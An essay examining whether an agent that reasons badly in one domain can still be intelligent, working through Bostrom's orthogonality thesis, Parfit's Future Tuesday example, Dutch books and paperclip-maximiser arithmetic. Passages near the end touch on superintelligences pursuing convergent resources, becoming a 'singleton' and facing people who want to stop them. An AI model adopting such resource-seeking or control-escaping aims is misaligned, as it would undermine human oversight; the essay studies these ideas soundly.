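# Whether an agent that reasons badly about one domain can still be intelligent

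## What do "intelligence", "goal" and "blind spot" mean in this question?

Some people reason very well about most things and very badly about one. Suppose an engineer designs sound bridges, runs a large firm and usually wins at chess, but is certain that NASA faked the moon landings. Friends have shown her the photographs, the rock samples and other countries' tracking records, and she explains each away with the kind of argument she would reject at once if a contractor used it about a cracked beam. Is she a highly intelligent person with one gap, or does the gap make her less intelligent than she looks? Most people would probably call her intelligent, but the question is harder if she applies for a job planning a moon landing.

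Philosophers of artificial intelligence discuss this question because of a parenthetical remark by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper about what advanced artificial agents might want, he wrote that an agent could be extremely intelligent, or even superintelligent, "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". He gave no example. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what "intelligence", "goal" and "blind spot" mean, and the people who argue about it do not all use these words in the same way.

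### Goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. The engineer checks a load table because she wants the bridge to stand. She may want the bridge to stand because she wants her fee, and she may want the fee for a comfortable old age. The last goal in such a chain is a final goal.

*General purpose intelligence*, the forum draft of a paper by Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, describes a person with a gun to their head. The victim will carefully file papers or push buttons in whatever order the gunman likes. The victim's final goal is to avoid being shot, and the gunman now sets their instrumental goals, but the threat has not made them any more or less intelligent.

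Words like "pursue" suggest feelings, which a machine may not have. In the published version, *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong avoids this implication with a test he admits is informal. Under this test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a system ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

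### Intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent with this skill can predict what each available action would lead to and pick the one that best serves its ends, whether or not those ends are worthwhile. Armstrong prefers the term "efficiency" and keeps "intelligence" only because everyone else uses it. He counts an agent as intelligent if it can effectively achieve its goals in general situations, regardless of how it works internally.

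Armstrong's criterion and Bostrom's definition are equivalent for most purposes, but they differ on the engineer. By Armstrong's criterion, her belief about the moon landings does not make her less intelligent as long as none of her goals ever depends on it. By Bostrom's definition, she is slightly worse at prediction whether or not she needs the prediction, since she would be wrong about what a probe flying over the landing sites would photograph. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), the forum writer Arepo calls Bostrom's definition "shaky" for a related reason, because it may be hard to separate skill at predicting and planning from the particular results the agent is trying to predict and plan.

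The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), counts false beliefs against an agent more directly. He points out that a more intelligent agent should be *less* able to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes rejecting false propositions as well as accepting true ones. He also treats intelligence as having many dimensions, and says that an agent becomes more intelligent only if it improves on at least one dimension and declines on none. If the same rule applies to comparisons between people, the engineer is neither more nor less intelligent than a duller colleague with ordinary views about the moon, because she is ahead on some dimensions and behind on one. This would be a problem for anyone who, like Bostrom, wants to speak of an agent's "level" of intelligence.

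General intelligence is ability across a wide range of domains. A chess program can have a great deal of means-ends skill on a board of 64 squares and none anywhere else, so it has hardly any general intelligence. Superintelligence is more of the same: Bostrom's later book on the subject defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Armstrong's superhuman AI, similarly, beats the best human at all or almost all tasks. The words "virtually" and "almost" matter here, because they let an agent with a hopeless subject or two qualify. (Armstrong's definition of a merely *human-level* AI has no such allowance. It must do any task at least as well as an average person, so on a literal reading a machine with one bad gap could be superhuman without being human-level. He presumably did not intend this.)

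The relationship between general and instrumental intelligence is disputed. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that general intelligence goes beyond instrumental intelligence and includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. On their view, an agent that could find the best way to achieve any goal, but could never ask whether the goal was any good, would have full instrumental intelligence but incomplete general intelligence. Häggström replies that he would struggle to name any part of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and that all intelligence is therefore instrumental.

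### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's bracketed sentence is part of his argument for a larger claim, which he named the orthogonality thesis. He wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". For example, a machine might be far cleverer than any human, yet its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to maximise the number of paperclips in existence.

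Bostrom needs a sense of "intelligence" that an agent can satisfy without being fully rational. He states the thesis about intelligence because some philosophers use "rationality" for something with more normative content than he wants. If "intelligent" meant "fully rational", and a fully rational agent had to recognise what is worth wanting, high intelligence would restrict an agent's goals. The natural objection, that so clever a machine would see that counting sand is pointless and stop, would then succeed. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, defends Bostrom's choice of definition on practical grounds. An agent that can enclose a star to collect its energy is no less powerful if we define "intelligent" to exclude it.

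The blind-spot question therefore depends partly on how broadly Bostrom's sense of "intelligence" can apply. It has to allow an agent to be intelligent while lacking something that full rationality requires. It also has to imply that a very intelligent agent is good at achieving its goals, or his thesis would no longer be about the machines that worry him.

The phrase "more or less", which occurs twice in the thesis, covers some exceptions that Bostrom accepts. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory to hold complicated motives. An agent may need some processing power to connect its motives to its decisions. And a mind that strongly wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, will probably not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement (roughly, a true sentence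 that a given reasoner cannot prove) for the more intelligent being it might become. Becoming that being would make the goal impossible to achieve. He also excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity, provided that the goal does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

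None of these exceptions involves blind spots. *The domain of orthogonality*, an online essay critical of Bostrom, argues that blind spots create further exceptions, since each puts some goals beyond the agent's competence. It concludes that Bostrom's claim depends heavily on its two uses of "more or less".

The thesis also claims only that something is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Arbital's entry states the claim as "there exists at least one possible agent", and grants that particular designs may suit some goals and not others. The entry also separates a weak form of the thesis, on which some possible agent optimises for paperclips, from a strong form, on which that agent need not be twisted or inefficient or have any "weird defects of reflectivity". The strong form therefore implies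 that a strange goal does not need a blind spot to protect it, and that a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal even if it were able to notice how pointless it is.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes the strong and weak versions of the thesis differently. In the strong version, nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible in any given environment, while the weak version requires only that some suitable environment exist for nearly any pairing. The paper offers counterexamples to the strong version but does not challenge the weak one.

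Readers often take the thesis to say much more than this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible from two stronger claims, that there is a substantial chance of AI turning out unfriendly and that intelligence tells us almost nothing about an agent's goals. The essay seems right that Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments are almost entirely about possibility. Its evidence that readers are confused is thin, as its author admits. In one small poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals, but in a reworded version 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility.

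The distinction matters for judging some of the objections. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of organisms, and it gives some reason to doubt that minds with arbitrary goals are likely to arise, but much less reason to think they are impossible.

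The possibility of a superintelligence with a blind spot does not imply that one is likely, or that the flaw would stay in the domain where it started.

### Four things that pass for irrationality

People call an agent irrational for at least four different reasons, and arguments about Bostrom's remark tend to go wrong when they switch from one reason to another.

- An odd preference: a man wants to spend his life counting sand, knowing exactly what else he could do with it.
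- A false belief that the agent does not revise: the engineer goes on thinking that NASA faked the landings, whatever anyone shows her.
- A faulty way of inferring: a gambler puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain at 60 per cent too.
- A missing ability: a skilled negotiator cannot tell from people's faces what mood they are in.

The gambler's mistake is the easiest to quantify. He thinks 60 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and also for one that pays £1 if it does not. A bookmaker who sells him both takes £1.20 and pays out £1.00 whatever the weather. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and Bostrom discusses it as a case of incoherent belief. The gambler's beliefs are inconsistent with each other, so correcting a single fact about the weather would not fix his mistake.

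Only the last three are flaws in reasoning, as we can see from what correcting each case would change. If the engineer drops her false belief, she understands the world more accurately. If the gambler learns to make his probabilities add up to one, he stops accepting bets that are sure to lose. If the negotiator learns to read faces, she can work out things she could not before. If the sand-counter acquires a taste for music, he ranks the same outcomes differently, but he knows no more and plans no better. A blind spot is therefore a domain in which an agent reasons badly because of an unrevised false belief, a faulty way of inferring or a missing ability, and an odd preference does not count as one.

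Some cases are easy to misclassify. A man who wants to drink turpentine because he thinks it cures arthritis has an instrumental goal that depends on a false belief, and he will stop wanting to drink it once he stops believing that. If he wants to drink it for its own sake, knowing what it will do to him, he has an odd preference. Someone who has never heard of the moon landings, but believes in them once shown the evidence, is ignorant but has no blind spot, because she has reasoned well. Flaws can also support one another. The engineer's false belief has probably lasted because she weighs evidence on that subject by rules she uses nowhere else.

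Like the sand-counter, Bostrom's own example of an agent who may be less than fully rational has a strange preference. The example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who does not care at all about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that and says only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. The man makes no mistake about the facts, since he can know that Tuesday will hurt. The example can therefore show that strange preferences are compatible with great intelligence, but it leaves open whether bad reasoning is.

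Bostrom holds that intelligence is general skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. In his view, an agent can have an enormous amount of this skill and still reason badly in some domain, so a blind spot does not by itself show that the agent is unintelligent.

His critics hold that intelligence is always intelligence at achieving some goal, so we can't tell whether a blind spot counts against an agent without knowing the goal. It counts if correcting it would change how well the agent achieves that goal.

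## Why might bad reasoning about one thing leave an agent's intelligence intact?

Bostrom remarks, in brackets at the end of a paragraph about moral facts, that a superintelligence could lack full instrumental rationality in some domain. He gives no argument for this remark. However, in a later section of the same paper, about why agents might want to improve their own minds, he gives several reasons to think that some failures of reasoning do an agent very little harm. He does not connect these reasons to the remark, but they make a decent case for it.

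Bostrom defines intelligence as a general skill, and the argument is roughly that an agent can have a vast amount of it without having it in every domain, just as someone can be extremely well read without having read a Russian novel. Some gaps do so little harm that an agent would have no reason to close them even if it could. So one gap doesn't show that an agent is unintelligent, and we shouldn't expect even a superintelligence to have closed them all.

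### Three separate claims

Bostrom's remark comes at the end of a passage that makes three claims, which are easy to run together:

- An agent with a strange preference can be a flawless planner.
- An agent can lack a faculty that full rationality requires and still be a flawless planner.
- An agent can be superintelligent even though its own planning and predicting are flawed in some domain.

He illustrates the claim about preferences with Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. For the claim about faculties, he supposes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts any fully rational agent would grasp, and suggests that an agent without the faculty for grasping them might still plan perfectly well. In both cases he describes the agent's instrumental rationality as "impeccable".

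The bracketed remark is about an agent whose instrumental rationality is not impeccable. By Bostrom's definition this agent lacks some intelligence, and the question is how much. We can't answer that by looking at agents that have odd tastes or missing faculties but plan flawlessly. The orthogonality thesis does not seem to need the remark, which may have been only an aside. The claims about preferences and faculties are already enough to answer someone who objects that a truly rational machine would see that counting sand is pointless.

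### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man who cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his future will be. He cares equally about every part of it except future Tuesdays, which he does not care about at all. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. Parfit rules out every mistake that might explain the choice. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that "Tuesday" is only a label on a conventional calendar.

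Parfit writes that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational". He was arguing against followers of David Hume, who held that reasoning concerns only truth and falsity, so a desire can be unreasonable only if it involves a mistaken belief. Parfit answers that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that a pain's falling on a Tuesday is not a reason to prefer it. By "irrational" he means only "open to rational criticism", so Bostrom could accept all of this and still deny that the man is unintelligent.

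*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog essay replying to the philosopher Sharon Street, considers a version of this man who becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals. That man would be sensible to book his operations for Tuesdays, because he would suffer less. The essay rules out this explanation with a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday. Before the Tuesday suffering begins, someone will brainwash the man into thinking it is Wednesday, so that he does not become detached. The man Parfit had in mind still picks the Tuesday, knowing how bad it will feel.

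A man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays may be a less consistent planner than Bostrom implies. During each Tuesday he cares about pain in the normal way, so he tries to escape the agony he arranged on Monday. Suppose he has booked a painful operation, and the surgeon charges £10 to rebook. On Tuesday morning he will pay to postpone it until the following Tuesday, which doesn't trouble him because it is a future Tuesday. A week later he will pay another £10. He could go on like this for years, unless he foresees the problem on Monday and tells the surgeon to ignore anything he says the next day. At any given moment he can plan flawlessly for what he cares about then, but his efforts on different days may cancel out.

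A few patterns of preference would make good planning impossible. Parfit also thinks it irrational to prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Someone with these preferences who starts with Z would pay a little to swap it for Y, a little more to swap Y for X, and more again to swap X for Z. They would end up with Z again and less money. Economists call such a person a money pump. Strange preferences are therefore not always compatible with flawless planning, although the Tuesday man's preferences on any one day are easy to rank.

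Since the man makes no error, the case supports only the claim about preferences. To support the bracketed remark, Bostrom would need an example of a man who gets something wrong about Tuesdays.

### Incoherent beliefs and the clever bookmaker

Bostrom does discuss one real failure of reasoning, the kind that costs the gambler 20 pence when he pays £1.20 for two tickets that together return £1. His credence (degree of belief) is 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, so he values each ticket at 0.6 × £1, or 60 pence. If the bookmaker lowers the price to 59 pence, the gambler expects a penny's profit on each ticket, but the pair still loses him 18 pence. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) explains that someone who accepts each of these bets on its own would refuse them as a bundle. The gambler goes wrong because he prices the tickets separately, though anybody can see that the bundle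 pays exactly £1.

The trick works with other numbers too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, whenever someone's betting odds break the rules of probability, there is a set of bets at those odds that guarantees one side a loss. With two tickets on opposite outcomes, the loss is the stake times the amount by which the credences add up to more than one, so with a stake of £1,000 a ticket the gambler would lose £200. If his credences added up to less than one, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from him instead of selling them. With some restrictions on the bets, no such set of bets exists for someone whose odds obey the rules.

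The risk of exploitation looks like a good reason for any agent to tidy up its beliefs. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) expected AI systems to improve themselves, and headed one section of his paper "AIs will want to be rational". Harris, summarising a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, describes the argument that an AI would accept a series of trades in which it was sure to lose something valuable if it did not maximise expected utility (roughly, choose the option with the best probability-weighted result). Bales rejects this argument, including its assumption that AI will avoid exploitation.

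Bostrom himself replies that the trap matters only to agents likely to fall into it. A gambler who doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or who never bets, has little to lose. He may even gain by leaving his beliefs inconsistent, since fixing them takes effort and some inconsistent beliefs win social approval. *AI prediction case study 5*, an online essay about Omohundro's argument, likewise notes that an agent may be exploitable in theory without being exploited much.

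The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely supports this. The sure loss becomes real only if the two sides place and settle the bets. Even then, a careless bookmaker might buy both tickets from the gambler at 60 pence each, giving the gambler a sure profit of 20 pence. Incoherent odds are reliably ruinous only for an agent that must quote odds, must take bets at those odds, and faces an opponent who plays well. A dealer who must quote prices on a stock exchange comes fairly close to this position, but most people do not.

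But the trap does not strictly need a bookmaker. Suppose a farmer with the gambler's beliefs will lose £1,000 of hay if it rains tomorrow and £1,000 of seedlings if it does not. Covering the hay costs £590, and so does watering the seedlings. He puts the chance of each loss at 0.6, so both precautions look worthwhile, and he spends £1,180 to prevent a loss that would have been exactly £1,000 if he had done neither. Still, this only happens when the stakes and prices match closely, and they usually won't unless somebody has arranged it.

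The limited evidence about people also favours Bostrom. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched the literature for cases in which inconsistency had harmed anyone. In 107 articles on money pumps, they found no one who had become one. They also looked at 1,036 articles on topics including preference reversals, where, for example, someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Only four of the studies tested whether reversals cost people money. In all four, people reversed less often or lost less once the experimenters started to exploit them. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33 per cent to below 5 per cent after nine rounds.

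Arkes and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence that inconsistency does harm is not evidence that it does none, which matters here because hardly anyone had looked. The experiments also support Bostrom less than they first appear to. If people mostly drop an inconsistency when it starts to cost them money, it was a shallow flaw, and we learn little from it about flaws they cannot correct.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) measured how consistent and how accurate men's beliefs about a prostate-cancer screening test were, and found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to economic loss. Among the 125 academics in the study, almost all of them economists, consistency and accuracy had a correlation of zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. But the men's beliefs about the test's pros and cons did not explain who said they had taken it, so this study also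 provides little evidence of how much inconsistency harms someone who acts on his beliefs.

Incoherence is also about the mildest flaw that Bostrom could have chosen. Arkes and colleagues compare someone who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1 per cent sure that it does with someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that it does and 1 per cent sure that it does not. The denier's beliefs are coherent and the believer's add up to 100.9 per cent, but the believer would take the right medicine. They cite an estimate that a belief like the denier's, held by the Mbeki government in South Africa, led to some 330,000 deaths. Even if incoherence usually does little harm, a false belief that nobody can shift may do a great deal.

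### What a piece of knowledge is worth

Bostrom's more general point is that an agent has no reason to want knowledge that it will never use, unless it happens to value knowledge for its own sake. He supports this in a footnote with a standard formula from decision theory:

value of information = (expected result of the best decisions made with the information) − (expected result of the best decisions made without it)

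A hypothetical paperclip maximiser must order its clips from one of two suppliers. Supplier A always delivers 100 clips, while Supplier B delivers either 300 or none, with equal probability. The machine has three possible policies if an informant can tell it in advance how many clips B will deliver.

| Policy | Clips if B delivers | Clips if B fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always order from A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
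| Always order from B | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Ask the informant, then order | 300 | 100 | 200 |

Without the informant, the machine's best option is to order from B, which yields 150 clips on average. With the informant's help, it averages 200, so it should be willing to give up as many as 50 clips for the information.

Suppose the informant offers to reveal the colour of B's lorries instead. The machine would order from B whatever the colour, so this fact is worth nothing to it. Facts about clips can be worthless too. If B were going to deliver either 200 or 300 clips, the machine would order from B in both cases. Learning the number would improve its forecast of tomorrow's stock but wouldn't get it any more clips. Bostrom concludes more generally that information has no value for you if you know it will never affect your decisions.

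The formula also implies that the value of information is never negative, since an agent that learns something can always act as if it had not. Bostrom warns that this holds only in an idealised model, where agents do not care about knowledge for its own sake and cannot read each other's minds. Outside the model, knowledge can do harm. Someone halfway through a detective story would rather not know who did it. A negotiator who knows that her client would settle for half may reveal this through her manner, so she may be better off if her client never tells her.

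The formula is difficult to apply to blind spots because it measures what an agent loses through ignorance, and an agent with a blind spot may be mistaken as well as ignorant. Imagine a machine that is wrongly certain that B will always deliver. It would pay nothing for the informant's report, because it thinks it already knows the answer. A machine that is certain B will always fail would pay nothing either. Yet if they believed the report, it would gain the optimistic machine 50 clips on average, and the pessimistic one, which has been ordering from A, 100 clips. We therefore can't assume that a clever agent will correct its harmful blind spots and leave only the harmless ones, because an agent with a false belief often can't see how much it is losing by holding it.

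### Experts, effort and the sea squirt

Bostrom also suggests that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for its own knowledge or intelligence. The engineer who thinks NASA faked the moon landings can hire a solicitor to read her contracts, so her ignorance of the law costs her only a fee. An adviser seems less likely to help with her belief about the moon landings, because she would have to choose the adviser and would distrust anyone who told her the truth. Expert advice probably makes up for ignorance and missing abilities much better than for stubborn false beliefs.

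Thinking also takes time and effort, and knowledge takes up storage. Arkes and colleagues point out that checking *n* beliefs for consistency, two at a time, takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 45 comparisons for ten beliefs and 499,500 for a thousand, and they would still miss any three beliefs that conflict only as a group. Doubling the number of beliefs roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so making a mind bigger does not by itself solve the problem.

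Some AI researchers' definitions of rationality account for limited computing resources, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) describe in *(Ir)rationality in AI*. For example, an agent has "bounded optimality" if its expected performance is at least as good as that of any other agent with the same computing resources. The paper also mentions learning systems that sometimes act at random to explore, which looks foolish move by move but can earn more reward over time. By these standards, a machine that leaves a small inconsistency unresolved may be making the best use of its resources.

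Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and digests part of its own brain, for which it now has less need. But the example exposes a weakness in the argument, because the sea squirt becomes less intelligent even though it loses nothing it needs.

Evidence that a flaw is harmless is therefore not enough to show that an agent with the flaw is intelligent. Bostrom's argument also requires that intelligence be defined as skill in general, and that the agent still have an enormous amount of this skill despite the flaw.

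### How much the case establishes

It seems hard to deny that an agent could reason badly about one thing and still be intelligent. A machine might outperform every human at science, strategy, engineering and everything else, except that its credences about tomorrow's weather in one small village add up to 1.2. It owns nothing in the village and has no plans there. Despite this error, the machine would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so it would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. One example is enough, since Bostrom claims only that an agent *could* be like this.

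The example is convincing partly because the flaw is small and we have assumed that it does not spread beyond the village. It would be much less convincing if the machine could not handle probabilities at all. Prediction is a large part of what Bostrom means by intelligence, so a machine that misjudged every uncertain outcome would not be very intelligent in his sense.

Whether a gap in an agent's reasoning is harmless also depends on the agent's goals. Bostrom thinks a rational agent would place a very high value on improving its own mind if its goals had more or less no upper limit and it was in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. A machine with the goal of turning a galaxy into paperclips will need far more facts than one with the goal of making a single boxful, and it may eventually need facts about the village in order to build a factory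 there. The argument that gaps are harmless is therefore weakest for some of the machines that worry Bostrom most.

Bostrom agrees with his critics that the usefulness of a cognitive ability "depends both on the agent's final goals and its situation". He would still call the machine with the odd weather beliefs intelligent without first asking what its goals are, whereas they would ask first. But on both accounts, we have to know an agent's goals before we can say how much a blind spot hinders it.

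## When does a blind spot make an agent worse at its goal?

The online essay that faults Bostrom for relying on the words "more or less" accepts that a flawed agent is not necessarily unintelligent. But it argues that the same flaw can make the agent unintelligent with respect to some goals, depending on how each goal overlaps with the domain in which the agent reasons badly.

This seems right, and nothing in Bostrom's paper conflicts with it. But the essay's main example does not support it.

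### Why the Tuesday man is the wrong example

The essay imagines that Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays has the goal of minimising the suffering in his whole life. He will accept agony on Tuesdays to avoid small pains on other days, so his total suffering may be enormous. The essay concludes that his planning is far from impeccable with respect to that goal.

Parfit's man, who is indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays, doesn't have the goal of minimising his lifetime suffering. If he did, he would care about Tuesdays, since a seventh of his life falls on them. He wants something more like minimal suffering on the other six days, and he is good at getting it. Armstrong's informal test for whether an agent has a goal gives the same result. Wherever the man starts, he tends to end up with comfortable Wednesdays, but he doesn't reliably keep his lifetime suffering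 down.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* makes a similar point about Sharon Street's version of the man, who becomes detached from pain every Tuesday. If he would choose moderate suffering on a Wednesday over intense suffering on a Tuesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays.

On one reading that Street distinguishes, the man's preferences change at midnight, almost as if a new agent took over his body each Tuesday. Two agents who fight over one body may each be reasoning perfectly well. So the conflict may not show bad reasoning, even if the goal belongs to the whole person rather than to the man on any one day, as a defender of the example might say.

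Judging the man by a goal he doesn't have wouldn't show that he is bad at pursuing his own. A chess champion who is trying to win does terribly by the standard of losing quickly, but nobody thinks this makes her bad at chess.

A thought experiment in Arbital's entry helps separate what an agent wants from what it can do. Suppose aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. Few of us care about paperclips, but we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. Now suppose the aliens offer Parfit's man a fortune to keep his lifetime suffering low, and he wants the money. He would start avoiding pain on Tuesdays at once, because he has always known how to, despite his indifference.

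### The same man with a false belief

We can fix the example by replacing the man's indifference with a false belief. He now wants to suffer as little as possible every day, but he is convinced that he does not feel pain on Tuesdays. Each week he needs a treatment that causes 1 unit of pain on Monday or 10 on Tuesday. He expects 1 unit on Monday and none on Tuesday, so he books Tuesday and suffers 10. Without the false belief, he would have booked Monday and suffered 1.

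The harm a blind spot does to a given goal is the result the agent would get without it minus the result the agent gets with it. If pain counts as negative, this man's belief makes his result worse by (−1) − (−10) = 9 units a week, or 468 a year. The aliens' money would not help, because he would keep booking Tuesdays, confident that he was about to earn it.

Street's version of the man, whom she calls Indy, would also book Tuesday. He stops minding pain every Tuesday, so reliably that if he were locked in a dungeon he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing the change. Parfit's man books Tuesday because he doesn't care whether he'll suffer then, Indy because he knows he won't, and the deluded man because he wrongly thinks he won't. Only the deluded man has a blind spot. All three make the same booking, so to identify him we have to ask who would change it if he knew the truth.

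Suppose the deluded man's final goal is to make paperclips, and he makes 1,000 a week when he isn't in pain. If pain doesn't affect his work, he makes 1,000 whichever day he books his treatment. If each unit of pain reduces his output by 20 paperclips, he loses 20 with a Monday treatment and 200 with a Tuesday treatment. He books Tuesday because he thinks he won't feel any pain that day and so won't lose any paperclips.

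| Goal and circumstances | Weekly result without the false belief | Weekly result with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least suffering | 1 unit of pain | 10 units of pain | 9 units |
| Most paperclips; pain doesn't affect output | 1,000 clips | 1,000 clips | 0 |
| Most paperclips; each unit of pain loses 20 clips | 980 clips | 800 clips | 180 clips |

The two paperclip cases involve the same flaw and final goal, but the agent loses no clips to the flaw in one case and 180 in the other. According to the critical essay, the goal determines whether a flaw matters, but this leaves out the agent's circumstances. Bostrom does mention these when he discusses which cognitive abilities are useful.

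Even when the goal is to avoid suffering, the belief does no harm in some weeks. If the treatment caused 2 units of pain on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, the man would book Tuesday and be right by luck.

### Three routes to overlap

A blind spot overlaps a goal when correcting it would change how well the agent achieves that goal. There seem to be three ways this can happen.

A blind spot can make an agent worse at its goal when the goal is about the domain it reasons badly about, as when a man who is wrong about pain wants to avoid pain. An engineer who thinks NASA faked the moon landings would have the same problem if her goal were to write an accurate history of the Apollo programme.

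A blind spot can make an agent worse at its goal when the best way to reach that goal depends on the domain it reasons badly about. If the engineer wants to land a crew on the moon, she doesn't care about history for its own sake, but her blind spot about it will lead her to throw away the best data anyone has on how to land there. The same problem affects the man who loses 20 clips for each unit of pain.

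Finally, other agents may exploit the flaw. Suppose a rival manufacturer hears about the man's belief and offers him 5 clips a week to take over a job that causes 10 units of pain every Tuesday. He accepts because the 5 clips look free, but he loses 200 and ends up 195 worse off. Nobody would have made him this offer if he had been sane about Tuesdays. A bookmaker does much the same thing when he sells incoherent bettors a set of bets that is sure to lose. Unlike bad luck, a rival can target the flaw deliberately, and has good reason to repeat the offer on a larger scale.

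The flaw occasionally helps. Suppose an extortionist could demand 150 clips from the man by threatening him with 10 units of pain next Tuesday. A man who knew that the pain would lose him 200 clips would hand over the 150. The deluded man would refuse, and if the extortionist foresees this and doesn't threaten him, his false belief saves him 150 clips, even though it still overlaps his goal. If the extortionist carries out the threat anyway, the man ends up 50 clips worse off than if he had handed over the 150. Bostrom allows for cases like this when he says that an agent may have strategic reasons to prefer less knowledge.

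None of this so far restricts the orthogonality thesis, which needs only one possible agent for each pairing of intelligence and goal. If the deluded man is bad at avoiding suffering, some other agent could have the same goal without the delusion. Overlap would restrict the thesis only if every agent with a certain goal *had* to have a flaw that interfered with it. The strong form of the thesis, as Arbital's entry states it, denies that strange goals require such flaws. The critical essay argues for a restriction of this kind in the case of moral facts, but its general point about overlap limits only the agents that have the flaws.

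### Why ambitious goals are more exposed

Most agents probably have many gaps that do them no harm. According to *orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post summarising an argument by the writer Beren, an agent doesn't need to learn features of its environment that are irrelevant to its reward, and full generality would take too many resources. For example, a machine can sort letters without any information about what letters are for.

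The more an agent tries to do, the more of its environment is relevant. Suppose, for illustration, that each project has an independent 1 per cent chance of needing the domain in which the agent reasons badly. With *n* projects, the chance that at least one needs it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Projects the goal requires | Chance that at least one needs the domain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
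| 500 | 99% |

Real projects are not independent, and the table gives only the chance of some overlap, which might cost very little.

Some domains matter for nearly every goal. This follows from the instrumental convergence thesis, the other main claim in Bostrom's paper. It holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because things like survival, better technology and more resources are useful for almost anything. If so, a blind spot about engineering or energy will hinder an ambitious sand-counter about as much as an ambitious paperclip maximiser. Bostrom's account therefore supports his critics on this point, because the more the agents' means converge, the fewer domains there are in which a flaw could be harmless.

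Arithmetic is an extreme case. Arbital's entry imagines a sceptic who asks whether the arguments for minds with odd goals would equally show that there are minds that think 2 + 2 = 5. It answers that the parallel fails, partly because there is no obvious reason to think such a mind could avoid being at a disadvantage. An agent that wants paperclips can do science as well as one that wants people to be happy, but an agent that can't add will struggle to achieve either goal.

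Even an agent with a modest goal might eventually find a use for almost any branch of knowledge. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to keep checking that there really are 32, as long as checking doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about. However, the benefit of each new check soon becomes tiny, so even blind spots relevant to its goal will barely make it worse at achieving that goal.

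A blind spot is more likely to hurt an agent with an ambitious goal, partly because ambitious goals involve more dealings with other people. Someone who wants a box of paperclips can buy some wire and bend it, but someone who wants half the world's steel has to deal with its owners, and being wrong about contract law, prices or what angers a government can ruin the plan. The owners will also study such a buyer much more carefully than they would study someone buying a little wire, and some will look for mistakes to exploit.

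If an agent became what Bostrom calls a singleton, which here means a superintelligence with no serious rivals or opposition, nobody would be left to exploit its flaws. Those flaws could still spoil its plans in other ways, and before becoming a singleton it would presumably meet plenty of people who wanted to stop it.

### Would the agent repair the flaw?

An agent has a motive to correct a blind spot that interferes with its goal. Bostrom expects many kinds of agent to want better reasoning because it helps them get what they want. If a flaw makes a paperclip maker produce 180 fewer clips a week, fixing it would be worth giving up as many as 180 clips a week.

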